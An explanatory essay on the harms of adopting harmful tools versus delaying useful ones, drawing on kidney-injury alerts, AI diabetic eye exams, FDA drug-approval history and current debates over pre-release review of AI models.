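# When caution about new AI tools causes harm

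## The two errors: adopting a harmful tool and withholding a useful one

An institution deciding whether to adopt a new tool can make two opposite errors. It can adopt a tool that does net harm (an error of commission), or it can reject or delay one that would have done net good (an error of omission). Regulators, doctors and economists have argued for decades about how to balance the two, mostly over medicines. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because hospitals, companies and governments now have to decide about new software far more often than anyone can run a careful trial of it.

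Hospital alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, come close to an error of commission. The alert is simple software, cruder than AI. It compares a patient's latest blood test with earlier ones and warns the doctor if the kidneys seem to be failing. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, made such alerts compulsory in its laboratory systems in 2015, according to *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients*. The largest randomised trial came six years later, when Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, reported on 6,030 patients in six hospitals affiliated with Yale University. Overall the alerts made no difference to whether patients got worse, needed dialysis or died. But at the two non-teaching hospitals 15.6% of patients with an alert died, against 8.6% of those without,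 as Physician's Weekly reported. Wilson said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) that the team had no single clear culprit. I

t is a result from two hospitals, and it may overstate the harm. Pooling 13 studies with 41,837 patients, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, found no significant fall in deaths, somewhat less worsening of the injury, and more dialysis.

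The slow adoption of AI eye exams for diabetes is an example of an error of omission. People with diabetes need an eye exam every year because the disease can damage the retina without symptoms until late. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that reads a photograph of the retina and gives a result without a doctor. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* (Channa, Wolf and colleagues, 2023) estimated that offering such exams across the United States would leave 27,000 fewer Americans with vision loss after five years than offering exams at an eye clinic. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reported that only 0.09% of the diabetes patients in a database covering 62 US healthcare organisations had received an AI exam by the end of 2023. The 27,000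 figure comes from a model, since nobody has yet followed patients for long enough to observe the effect. All four researchers who built the model also worked on a trial of the exam whose listed affiliations include its maker, Digital Diagnostics.

The possible outcomes fit in a small table.

| | The tool does net good | The tool does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| The institution adopts it | People gain the benefit | Error of commission: the tool hurts people |
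| The institution withholds or delays it | Error of omission: people suffer harm the tool would have prevented | People escape the harm |

Economists know this as the screening problem of Sah and Stiglitz. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) restates it for groups of AI systems that vote on proposals. A group can accept a bad proposal or reject a good one, and each error causes its own loss. Because the two losses can differ greatly, rules for deciding under uncertainty need to include both, as well as the odds that the tool is good.

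The same tool can do good in one place and harm in another. Steroids given to women about to give birth prematurely help the baby's lungs mature. *Antenatal corticosteroid administration for foetal lung maturation* reports that in the first trial, with 282 women, newborn deaths were 3% with the drug and 15% without. *Antenatal Corticosteroids for Preterm Birth* recounts that relatively few premature babies benefited over the next two decades, partly because doctors feared side effects and doubted the trial's methods. That was an error of omission, and probably a very large one. The opposite problem came later, when international bodies pushed for a rapid worldwide scale-up, as Iain Chalmers, founding director of the Cochrane Centre, which reviews medical trials, described in 2016. A large trial in poorer countries found 3.5 extra newborn deaths for every 1,000 women exposed to the scale-up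 programme. The World Health Organization responded by restricting the steroids to places that can date the pregnancy accurately, rule out infection in the mother and look after the newborn. In 2020 a Cochrane review that added trials from poorer settings concluded that the drug itself reduces newborn deaths in rich and poor settings alike, so the harm probably came from how and where the programme used it.

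### Why errors of omission are hard to see

Channa and colleagues' model illustrates why it is hard to identify the people harmed by withholding a useful tool. It estimates that, out of every 100,000 people with diabetes, 1,625 would lose vision within five years if they relied on eye clinics, and 1,535 would if they got the AI exam. The exam would spare 90 people, but no doctor, relative or court could pick them out, because all 1,625 have the same disease and the same story. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms*, which concerns an AI tool that advises doctors when to skip a blood test, makes the general point that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so it has to be estimated.

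Harm from using a tool more often leaves evidence than harm from withholding one. Thalidomide caused birth defects so unusual that doctors could trace them to the drug, and those defects led to the 1962 US drug law. A surgeon can file a report with the FDA when a navigation device misleads him, but no form exists for reporting harm from not using a device.

This asymmetry has limits. Nobody could have identified the patients whom the kidney alerts may have killed, either, since people with failing kidneys often die anyway. If Wilson and colleagues had not compared two groups, those deaths would have gone as unnoticed as the 90 cases of vision loss. Victims go unnoticed when the harm looks like ordinary bad luck, which is true of nearly all errors of omission but only some errors of commission.

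### The cost of delay

The cost of delay is the benefit that people lose while a useful tool is not in use. The basic estimate multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{cost of delay} = N \times T \times \Delta r \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of people affected each year, $T$ is the delay in years, $\Delta r$ is the reduction in risk for each person who gets the tool (net of any harm it does), and $s$ is the share of affected people who would have received it.

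In an invented example, a condition affects 1,000,000 people a year, and an early study finds that a new warning tool cuts their risk of death from 2.0% to 1.6%, or 4 deaths in every 1,000 people. Approval takes three years longer than it needed to. If every patient would have had the tool, the delay led to 1,000,000 × 3 × 0.004 = 12,000 deaths. If the tool works only half as well in ordinary hospitals as it did in the study, the figure drops to 6,000. If, in addition, only 15% of patients would have been at a hospital that used it, the figure drops to 900. That is still a lot of deaths, but a headline reporting 12,000 would be too high by a factor of 13. If the tool in fact raised the risk of death by 1 in 1,000, then with the same 15% of patients, the delay prevented 450 deaths.

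People who quote a cost of delay usually know $N$ and $T$ fairly well. The argument is nearly always about the other two terms, and the eye exam illustrates both. Channa and colleagues already used fairly realistic assumptions to estimate the benefit per person. They assumed that 95% of patients would accept an AI exam on the spot, that 20% would go to an eye clinic for one, and that only about a quarter would stick to the treatment that followed. If all of them did, another 110,000 people in the model would avoid vision loss, about four times as many as the exam helps by itself.

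The 27,000 still assumes that clinics offer the exam to all 30 million Americans with diabetes in the calculation. At the 0.09% who actually got one, the same model implies something like 25 people. Other medical AI has been similarly scarce. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, found insurance claims for AI software for 8,272 of 15,994,063 American adults between 2018 and 2023. (Most of those adults had no need of the services in question, so this is a floor on $s$ and a poor estimate of it.)

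An estimate of the harm from delaying a tool can be too low if it uses the tool's early share of use, and will be too high if it assumes universal use. Use of a new tool normally grows over time, and Zhang and colleagues counted 335 uses in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023. If starting earlier only makes the same growth happen sooner, people gain extra time at the highest level of use, before something better replaces the tool.

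### Where the waiting happens

Delay can come from the regulator that permits a tool, the institution that buys it, or the person who is supposed to use it. Removing the delay at one of these points does little good if the tool is then delayed at the next.

The FDA finished its review of the eye exam in 2018, so it was not what kept the tool from patients after that. Insurers had a billing code for the exam from January 2021, and the maker reports having it in over 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. But use stayed flat, at 58 exams per 100,000 diabetes patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. At that rate nationwide, an extra year on the market would have added around 18,000 exams and, on the model's figures, spared fewer than 20 people vision loss.

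*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* notes that the NHS lists at least 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of them legally necessary. Some buyers also refuse certain uses of AI outright, as technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other American hospital groups explain in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026). They have reasons to be wary, since buyers also adopt tools they shouldn't, though these mistakes usually cost money without injuring anyone. Published a month later, *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) lists products that hospitals dropped because patients ignored them or because Epic, the hospitals' main records supplier, had made them redundant.

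The last delay is with doctors and patients, and it held up the steroids for two decades. Diabetes patients also often skip the trip to an eye clinic. In a trial with young people, only 22% of those who got the usual advice to see an eye doctor had the exam, according to the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*. Offering the exam in the room where patients already see their diabetes doctor removes that delay, which is why the AI exams in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) raised the number of patients examined.

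### What a randomised trial adds

Every term in the formula except the first two depends on knowing what a tool does. A simple comparison of results before and after a hospital starts using the tool mixes its effect with the effects of other changes, such as new staff, the end of flu season, or a new manager who pays attention to the problem.

A randomised trial assigns people, clinicians or hospitals by chance to use the tool or go without it over the same period. Staff, seasons and managers then affect both groups alike, so the tool is the only systematic difference between them. Statisticians can work out how large a gap in outcomes chance alone would produce.

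Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested kidney alerts on 2,208 patients at a hospital in Nanjing, choosing at random whether the system messaged the doctor's phone. The messages changed what doctors did. In the alert group, 82.6% of patients got new intravenous fluids within two days, against 61.8% of the others. But patients did no better. Within 28 days, 35.6% of the alert group and 34.0% of the other group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. Li, Wu and colleagues note that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies of such alerts had reported that patients benefited.

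A before-and-after study of kidney injury alerts can mislead because the alerts may change which cases doctors record. In Nanjing, doctors wrote kidney injury into the discharge record of 49.9% of patients in the alert group and 27.3% in the other group. If the hospital had simply turned the alerts on for everyone and compared death rates among recorded cases before and after, the later cases would have included many patients whom doctors used to overlook, presumably the milder ones. The death rate would have fallen even if no more patients survived.

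The same weakness can make a tool look worse than it is. Acclarent, a device company, added AI to a system that guides surgeons in sinus operations. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, says the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of problems in roughly the three years before the change and at least 100 since. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot establish that the AI hurt anyone. The later period is longer, more surgeons may have used the device, and people may report problems more readily when a product has AI in it.

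Trial results may not hold outside the places where the trials were run, as happened when steroids were scaled up. Trials also take time, and the one in Nanjing enrolled patients for more than two years. If the tool works, the delay harms patients who go without it, though less than it seems, since half the patients in the trial get the tool.

### Three positions

People who accept all this still disagree about what institutions should do, and some think institutions wait too long. In *When Inaction Becomes Negligence in the Age of AI* (MedCity News), David Atashroo predicts that courts will start to hold hospitals liable for harm that available AI could have prevented. Atashroo is a medical executive at Qventus, which sells AI software to hospitals, so he has an interest in this view, but his argument can be judged on its merits.

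Others want proof before adoption. Medical Economics (2026) reports on a framework under which a hospital may need to postpone adopting an AI tool if it cannot say what the tool should achieve for patients and staff as well as for its budget. Estiri (2026), in *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*, adds that hype has an unseen cost too. His example is two AI drug companies that merged in 2024 after spending hundreds of millions of dollars without getting a drug approved.

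A third group says the right pace depends on the tool. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a mathematical model of how firms adopt AI, neither moving faster nor waiting is always better. Trying a tool early is worthwhile when the trial teaches the firm something it can keep, and waiting is worthwhile when a full commitment would be hard to reverse. A more ambitious version of this view sorts tools by purpose, and would speed up AI that protects people while holding back AI that endangers them.

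Much of this disagreement is about facts. People differ on whether good early results usually hold up in ordinary use, and on how many more people would get a tool if a regulator or hospital approved it sooner. They also differ on whether institutions use a delay to gather evidence or mostly just wait, and on whether an adopter who made a mistake can stop using the tool before it does much harm. But no trial will settle whether a death that an institution failed to prevent should weigh as much as a death that it caused.

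## The view that institutions wait too long: drug approval and its lesson for AI

People who think institutions wait too long usually argue from drug approval, where researchers have spent fifty years trying to measure the harm caused by delay. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, Sam Kazman asked, if a newly approved drug will start saving lives tomorrow, "how many people died yesterday waiting for the agency to act?" By "yesterday" Kazman meant the two or three years the FDA generally took to review an application. The institute campaigns against regulation, and many researchers on the question have ties to groups with a similar outlook. Their numbers therefore need checking, and some of them hold up fairly well.

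### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to refuse it. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry. His complaint was mostly about money, because he thought companies were patenting minor variants of old drugs and selling them at high prices on exaggerated claims. His bill made little progress until news arrived from Europe that thalidomide, a sedative that women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA had not approved thalidomide, but the manufacturer had given it to some American doctors to try out under very light rules.

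The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law also ended the 180-day limit on FDA review and gave the agency control over how companies ran their clinical trials.

Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call this law the second disaster, and the worse of the two. They point out that thalidomide did what its makers claimed, that its problem was safety, and that the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs. They are right that requiring proof of efficacy would not have stopped thalidomide, but they don't discuss the law's new controls on trials, which were relevant to how the drug had reached American patients. Hooper runs a consultancy and has advised drug companies on which projects to drop. Henderson was a health economist in the Reagan White House, and their article appeared in a Cato Institute magazine.

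### How Peltzman put a price on the law

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) was the first serious attempt to weigh the law's costs against its benefits. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had a grant from the University of Chicago and thanked Milton Friedman and George Stigler, two leading critics of regulation, for their comments.

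Peltzman began by estimating how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He counted only drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before, and fitted this equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

$$n_t = a + bX_{t-2} + cP_{t-2} - kN_{t-1}$$

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* measures prescriptions sold, *P* measures spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of new drugs that companies had already introduced since 1945. *X* and *P* date from about two years earlier because a drug then took about that long to develop. In the model, a growing market makes companies want more drugs on sale, and each year they close a share *k* (about two thirds) of the gap between the number they want and the number they have.

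The equation explained 80% of the variation before the law. Carried forward, it predicted 41 new drugs a year. Companies actually introduced 16.

That gap would be no loss if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman had to value them. He used consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. Before the law, new drugs cost about 1.2 times as much as older drugs for the same condition, and his demand curve implied that sales would fall to zero at 1.87 times. They took about 12.6% of prescriptions in the categories they entered, and those categories were worth about $1,222 million a year. In millions of dollars, the surplus from one year's new drugs was therefore:

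$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (1.87 - 1.20) \times 0.126 \times 1{,}222 \approx 52$$

The same calculation for drugs introduced after the law gives about $10 million. Patients were losing roughly $42 million a year on each year's new drugs, or $420 million once Peltzman included the benefits those drugs would have provided in later years, discounted at 10% a year.

Peltzman weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. If companies had been fooling buyers before 1962, he reasoned, sales of a new drug should have dropped as doctors found out. But new drugs from 1960 to 1962 held 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after launch. He estimated the waste on a crop of new drugs at $0.4 million in its first year, compared with $43 million of real benefit. His final estimate was a net loss of $330 million to $400 million a year, which he compared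 to a tax of 5% to 10% on all prescription drugs.

Peltzman also checked the result against expert opinion. Reading the American Medical Association's drug evaluations as harshly as he could, he found 16 doubtful drugs among 80 from before the law and 9 among 94 from after it. The share of doubtful drugs had halved, but the money wasted on them was about a third of the total benefit in both periods. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well as the law.

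The weakest step is the one about waste, which assumes that doctors and patients can tell within four years whether a drug works, and stop buying it if it doesn't. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, reached conclusions similar to Peltzman's but doubted this step, because worthless patent medicines had often made a great deal of money. The kidney alerts are another reason for doubt, since they looked helpful in most non-randomised studies. When experience misleads doctors that badly, steady sales are poor evidence that a product works.

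### Other reasons for the fall in new drugs

Peltzman blamed the law for the whole shortfall, but others have offered different explanations. The number of new drugs per year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for that drop through the market and the stock of existing drugs, but it rests on only 15 years of data. Gieringer noted that a similar decline occurred abroad, and that drug companies may have become more careful on their own because thalidomide had frightened the public. The FDA's own explanation was that science had temporarily run out of discoveries to exploit.

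The best evidence against a purely worldwide cause is a comparison with Britain. In 1960 and 1961, companies introduced 1.13 new drugs in the United States for every one in Britain. From 1966 to 1971, the figure was 0.52. If the science had dried up everywhere, the ratio should have stayed about the same. The comparison can't separate the law's effect from that of a change of mood among American companies, though, and a cautious reading is that regulation caused a large part of the fall. Gieringer also cites the economist Steven Wiggins, who used only 1970s data and found that regulation had cut the number of new drugs by 60%.

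### The drug lag and beta blockers

The other harm, besides fewer new drugs, is the drug lag, the delay between useful drugs reaching patients elsewhere and reaching Americans. William Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. A 1979 update, which he described in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, found much the same. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many reached Britain first as reached the United States first. The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium carbonate for mania and the 51st to approve rifampin for tuberculosis. For ten years from 1963, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, while Britain kept getting them.

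Wardell also gives an example of the FDA delaying research that could have produced the kind of evidence it insisted on. In 1969, by his account, an FDA reviewer blocked the drug company Squibb from testing whether aspirin prevents deaths in people who have already had a heart attack. Five years later, the National Institutes of Health began a $16 million publicly funded trial of the same question.

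Wardell directed a centre for the study of drug development at the University of Rochester and was an adjunct scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He called the 1962 efficacy requirement "in itself reasonable" and blamed the way FDA officials interpreted it. Hooper and Henderson, who cite him, would drop it altogether.

The most cited case is beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain, and only for limited uses. By 1974 there was clinical evidence that beta blockers could prevent deaths after a heart attack. In 1979 Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally. A trial published in 1981 showed that another, timolol, cut deaths among heart attack patients, and seven months later the FDA approved it for that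 purpose. The agency itself estimated that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. From that range, Gieringer calculated that the last seven months of waiting led to between 4,000 and 5,800 deaths, and the seven years from 1974 to between 45,000 and 70,000.

Practolol was an awkward example. *Testing times*, a history of the episode, calls it the first British drug disaster after thalidomide. Gieringer's list of drug accidents records 1,000 claims for harm from practolol in Britain, about 100 of them severe. Wardell knew that the drug was toxic but judged the harm small beside the benefit. By his figures he was right, since even four times as many claims, to allow for the larger American population, would be far fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. But a faster FDA might well have approved practolol before timolol, and the drug would then have harmed some Americans.

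### How far to trust the death counts

In his beta-blocker figures, Gieringer assumes that every patient who could benefit would have got the drug. His own data on blood pressure drugs show how unlikely that is. Those drugs arrived in the 1950s, yet around 1960 only 11.9% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control, and the figure reached about 45% only after a national campaign in the early 1970s. If beta blockers had also reached about 45% of patients, the seven-year estimate would fall to between 20,000 and 32,000 deaths. American doctors could also have prescribed propranolol for these patients any time after 1968, as Gieringer admits in a footnote, though few liked to use a drug for a purpose the FDA had not approved.

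The choice of starting date matters even more. At the same 45%, the delay led to about 2,000 deaths if counted from the 1981 trial, and more than ten times as many if counted from the 1974 evidence. People who think the FDA waited too long and people who think it waited for proof disagree about which date to use.

Gieringer's broader estimate, of 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade from slow approval, needs even more care. He asked medical experts how much of the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 they would credit to new drugs, and arrived at 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the period. If every drug had come a year later, each year's death rate would have looked like the previous year's, which works out at 37,000 to 76,000 extra deaths a decade. He then adjusted the figure for delays of 8 to 19 months and for doubts about tuberculosis drugs.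 But most of those gains came from drugs the FDA approved before 1962, when delays were short. So the estimate is a projection of how many deaths delay would cause if later drugs were equally good, not a count of deaths from actual delays.

Gieringer compared this with the harm that FDA caution had prevented, which he estimated at 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. The three biggest drug disasters since 1950 had all happened abroad. One was a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children. He thought the United States had avoided it by luck, because no company had applied to sell it there.

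Later writers have been less careful. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, an essay that argues for dropping the efficacy requirement, attributes to Gieringer an estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of deaths from delay. His rate gives about 48,000 to 276,000 deaths over the 23 years between the law and his paper, so only the upper end fits that description.

Some recent estimates attribute about 100 million deaths worldwide since 1962 to the roughly eight years that companies spend proving a drug works. They treat that time as pure delay and count everyone who died during it whom the drug would have saved. This method works only with hindsight. Wardell reported that about one in ten of the drugs that companies began testing in people won approval. Without the trials of whether drugs work, patients would also have been offered the other nine, and doctors would have had much less evidence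 for choosing among them. The method also assumes that the drugs would have reached people worldwide as soon as companies had shown they were safe.

The lag has shrunk. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found the United States still 1.9 years behind Britain on average, and 3.2 years behind for heart drugs. A 1992 law then gave the FDA review targets, whose effect on safety is disputed. By the late 1990s approvals were faster than they had been for decades, and researchers suggested that the lag might be disappearing.

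### What fast vaccine approval was worth

In *Peltzman Revisited*, Casey Mulligan (2021) looked for newer cases in which the harm from delay was easier to see, including generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Patients and doctors already know that these work, so slow approval screens out very little. In 2015 the FDA still took a median of 42 months to approve one, though the law allowed 180 days. Monthly approvals rose from 54 to 73 between May 2017 and April 2019, and prescription prices fell 1.5% relative to other prices, after rising 3.7% in the two years before. Mulligan estimated that patients gained more from cheaper drugs than they lost from the weaker incentive to invent new ones. Prices fell even faster over the next two years, when approvals had slowed again, so approvals can't be the whole explanation.

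The other case was the Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and the FDA authorised it on 18 December, far sooner than most experts had thought possible. Mulligan estimated what a further six-month delay would have cost the United States. The simple method multiplies half a year of deaths, at 500,000 a year, by the 90% that the vaccine is assumed to prevent and by $2.1 million per death, which gives $0.47 trillion. He used a low value because most victims were old or ill and had few years left. His starting value of $9.8 million, before he adjusted for age and illness, would give about $2.2 trillion.

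Mulligan's second method adds what people give up while they wait, such as work, schooling and medical appointments. The total is $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion, a range that comes mostly from his guess that the vaccine would raise private output by 3% to 10%. He points out that schools and employers could close without proving to anyone that closing was safe or effective, while the vaccine had to be proved safe and effective to the FDA. Mulligan had been chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and the paper credits the council's 2019 report on vaccines with helping to speed things up. A University of Chicago programme on choice and competition in healthcare funded the work.

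The COVID-19 vaccines are the strongest case for speed, and the FDA still waited for large randomised trials before authorising them. The government saved time by paying for factories before the results were in, and the FDA saved time by hurrying its review. Hooper and Henderson want to drop the proof requirement, which would be a different policy.

### From drugs to AI

The argument about drug approval applies most easily to medical software, which the FDA regulates under a 1976 law on medical devices. The Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care* estimates that getting software through review costs a few hundred thousand dollars for the simplest products and tens of millions for the riskiest. A review can take up to a year, by which time the company may have replaced the underlying AI model. Cato, which favours small government, thinks companies respond by building products that are exempt.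 It says OpenAI limited ChatGPT Health to general wellness advice to avoid FDA regulation, though the company may have had other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits. Cato would let such products skip review if their makers disclosed how they perform and reported harms to the FDA.

In 2026 the FDA asked for views on regulating medical devices that use generative AI and got hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers as well as hospitals. Hardly anyone got the diabetic eye exam even after the FDA had authorised it, which is a reason to doubt that review is what keeps such tools from patients.

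The wider dispute is over AI models themselves. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which models that might create security weaknesses would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a post whose writers had opposed AI licensing since 2023, responded with the beta-blocker story and warned that holding back one powerful model could do more harm than holding back a medicine. The order Trump signed in June was far weaker. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may choose to give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to trusted partners, and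 the order states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

In September David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, told a G20 meeting that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster (IANS, *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20*, 2026). He said that drugs can take years to approve, while companies release new models every two months. A month later Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI, called for such a system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

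Sacks has a point about speed. A drug is the same molecule for as long as it is sold, so a trial from ten years ago still applies. A company can change its software every week, so a year-long review may approve a version that no longer exists. Frequent changes also make old evidence less reliable, because a good result for last year's version may not hold for this year's. A drug has a few stated uses that a trial can test, but a general AI model has thousands, so it is much harder to say what would prove it safe or effective. Opponents of approval also have not estimated the benefit that would be lost to a delay. They know little about the terms of the cost-of-delay formula beyond the length of the wait, and a 30-day wait is a small fraction of the two years or more that drug companies once faced.

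Another difference between drugs and AI supports the case for a check. Gieringer's answer to slow drug approval was to let patients choose, with a clear warning on the label. That makes sense when the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit. But Hassett was worried about models that can find weaknesses in business and government networks. If someone uses one to break into a hospital's computers, the patients are put at risk without having had a choice.

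The drug evidence is also evidence against a particular kind of approval. Peltzman compared the 1962 law with the earlier system under the 1938 law, when companies already needed the FDA's agreement that a drug was safe and introduced about 40 new drugs a year. He therefore measured the harm from requiring proof that drugs work and removing the time limit. The FDA's long wait on beta blockers for heart attack patients was also a wait for proof that they worked. Hassett asked only for proof of safety, so his proposal is closer to the 1938 law than to the 1962 law. The lost time limit is a better argument for his opponents. By 1979, according to Wardell, the average drug application took 34 months to get through the FDA, and a safety check on AI models with no deadline and no agreed meaning of "safe" could become just as slow.

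## The view that proof should come first

People who want proof before adoption argue that a rule requiring tests creates knowledge nobody would otherwise have, and that without it doctors and buyers are mostly guessing. They don't deny that people can die because of the wait.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, worked out much of the theory. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the name "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. Left alone, a firm stops testing once it expects to make money from a launch. The regulator usually sets a higher bar, so the firm runs tests it would have skipped, and those tests account for most of the system's cost. Drug companies also earn most from their newest drugs, so they will soon need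 the FDA's approval again, which gives them a reason to behave well today.

The law professor Amy Kapczynski has argued that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tougher rules for AI companies, treats this as one of the main lessons in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Kapczynski's claim probably gives the FDA too much credit, since Carpenter and Ezell describe its standards developing alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics, many of them made outside the agency.

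### What the knowledge is worth

The value of testing depends on how many untested products work. Suppose companies have ten new drugs for a condition that affects 100,000 people a year. One drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients and the other nine do nothing. If all ten are on sale and doctors can't tell them apart, a tenth of patients get the good one, and it prevents 100 deaths a year. If the regulator keeps all ten off the market for five years of trials, 500 people die who would have lived. But after that every patient gets the good drug, which prevents 1,000 deaths a year, 900 more than when doctors were guessing. Within about seven months, the extra deaths prevented outnumber the 500 caused by the delay.

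Now suppose that eight of the ten work equally well. Guesswork would prevent 800 deaths a year, so during a five-year wait for trials, 4,000 people would die whom guesswork would have saved. After that, the trial results would prevent only 200 more deaths a year than guesswork, so it would take another 20 years to make up for the delay.

The useless drugs in this example do harm even though they are safe, because patients take them in place of one that works. The trials would be less useful if doctors soon noticed which drugs worked, as Peltzman assumed they would.

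Figures for untested products are hard to get, but the FDA's "accelerated approval" programme gives partial evidence. It lets companies sell some drugs on the strength of an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, before they have proved that patients live longer or better. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved through the programme between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later gave 33 of them full approval, 11 left the market and 8 were still waiting. Only two were withdrawn for safety reasons, so most of the other nine probably left because nobody could confirm that they helped. Both sides can cite these results, because patients spent years taking some drugs of doubtful value but also got 33 others sooner. The drugs in the programme had already passed early trials, though, so they were more promising than a typical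 untested drug.

Proof also helps the makers of good products, because a trial result distinguishes a useful drug from useless rivals. Doctors can refuse to prescribe a drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it, which the AI Now Institute calls a second line of defence, but they need evidence to make these decisions sensibly.

### Deadlines and drug safety

The 1992 law that sped up the FDA gave researchers a way to look for harm from haste. Drug companies began paying fees that fund the agency's reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to decide 90% of applications on time. The deadline was 12 months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority drug, one that promises a big improvement over existing treatments. In 1997 Congress cut the ordinary deadline to 10 months. Missing the targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars. Once an application was late, though, it no longer counted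 towards the target, so staff had much less reason to hurry it.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first checked whether the deadlines had changed the timing of decisions. For 1,034 drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance in each month of review that the agency would approve a drug still waiting. Under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the law. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month 12, then moved to month 10 when Congress moved the deadline. It is hard to see what besides the deadlines could have caused these changes.

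They then took 337 drugs from after the law and compared those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the rest. They counted four kinds of later trouble:

- a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label
- a withdrawal for safety reasons
- a safety alert
- the end of sales of some dose or form of the drug

The analysis adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of drugs that already treated the disease, and the company's experience. The near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts. The difference in discontinued forms was small enough that it could be due to chance.

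Ratios like these can make rare events sound common. An earlier study, published in 2008 by Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, gives a better sense of scale. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11. At the 5% rate, about 4 of the 88 would have been affected, so the difference is roughly nine drugs in 13 years.

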